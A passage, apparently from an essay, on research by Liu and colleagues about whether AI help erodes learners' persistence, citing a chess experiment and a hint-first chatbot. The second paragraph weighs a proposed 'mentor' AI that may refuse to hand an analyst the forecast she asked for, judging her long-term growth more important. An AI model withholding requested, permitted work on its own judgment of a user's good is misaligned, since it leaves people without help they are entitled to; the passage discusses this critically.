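The same chess experiment is also evidence against them. Removing one button more than doubled how much players improved. The players trained at home and could presumably have opened a free chess engine in another window, so a restriction may work even when people could get around it with a little effort. The chatbot that gave guidance first was even easier to get around, since people only had to ask for the answer, but most never did. Liu and colleagues say it is an open question whether guiding questions could prevent the loss of persistence, and that the people who asked for hints in their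 second experiment give some reason to look into it.

Their own remedy, an AI that acts like a mentor, would face many of the same obstacles. It has to guess whether the analyst wants to learn or just needs the forecast by noon. If it refuses at the wrong moment, she can switch to a competitor's AI that doesn't, so a developer that cares about her long-term ability may lose her as a customer. A human mentor has an advantage because he usually knows what she is trying to become good at, and she can't replace him as quickly.
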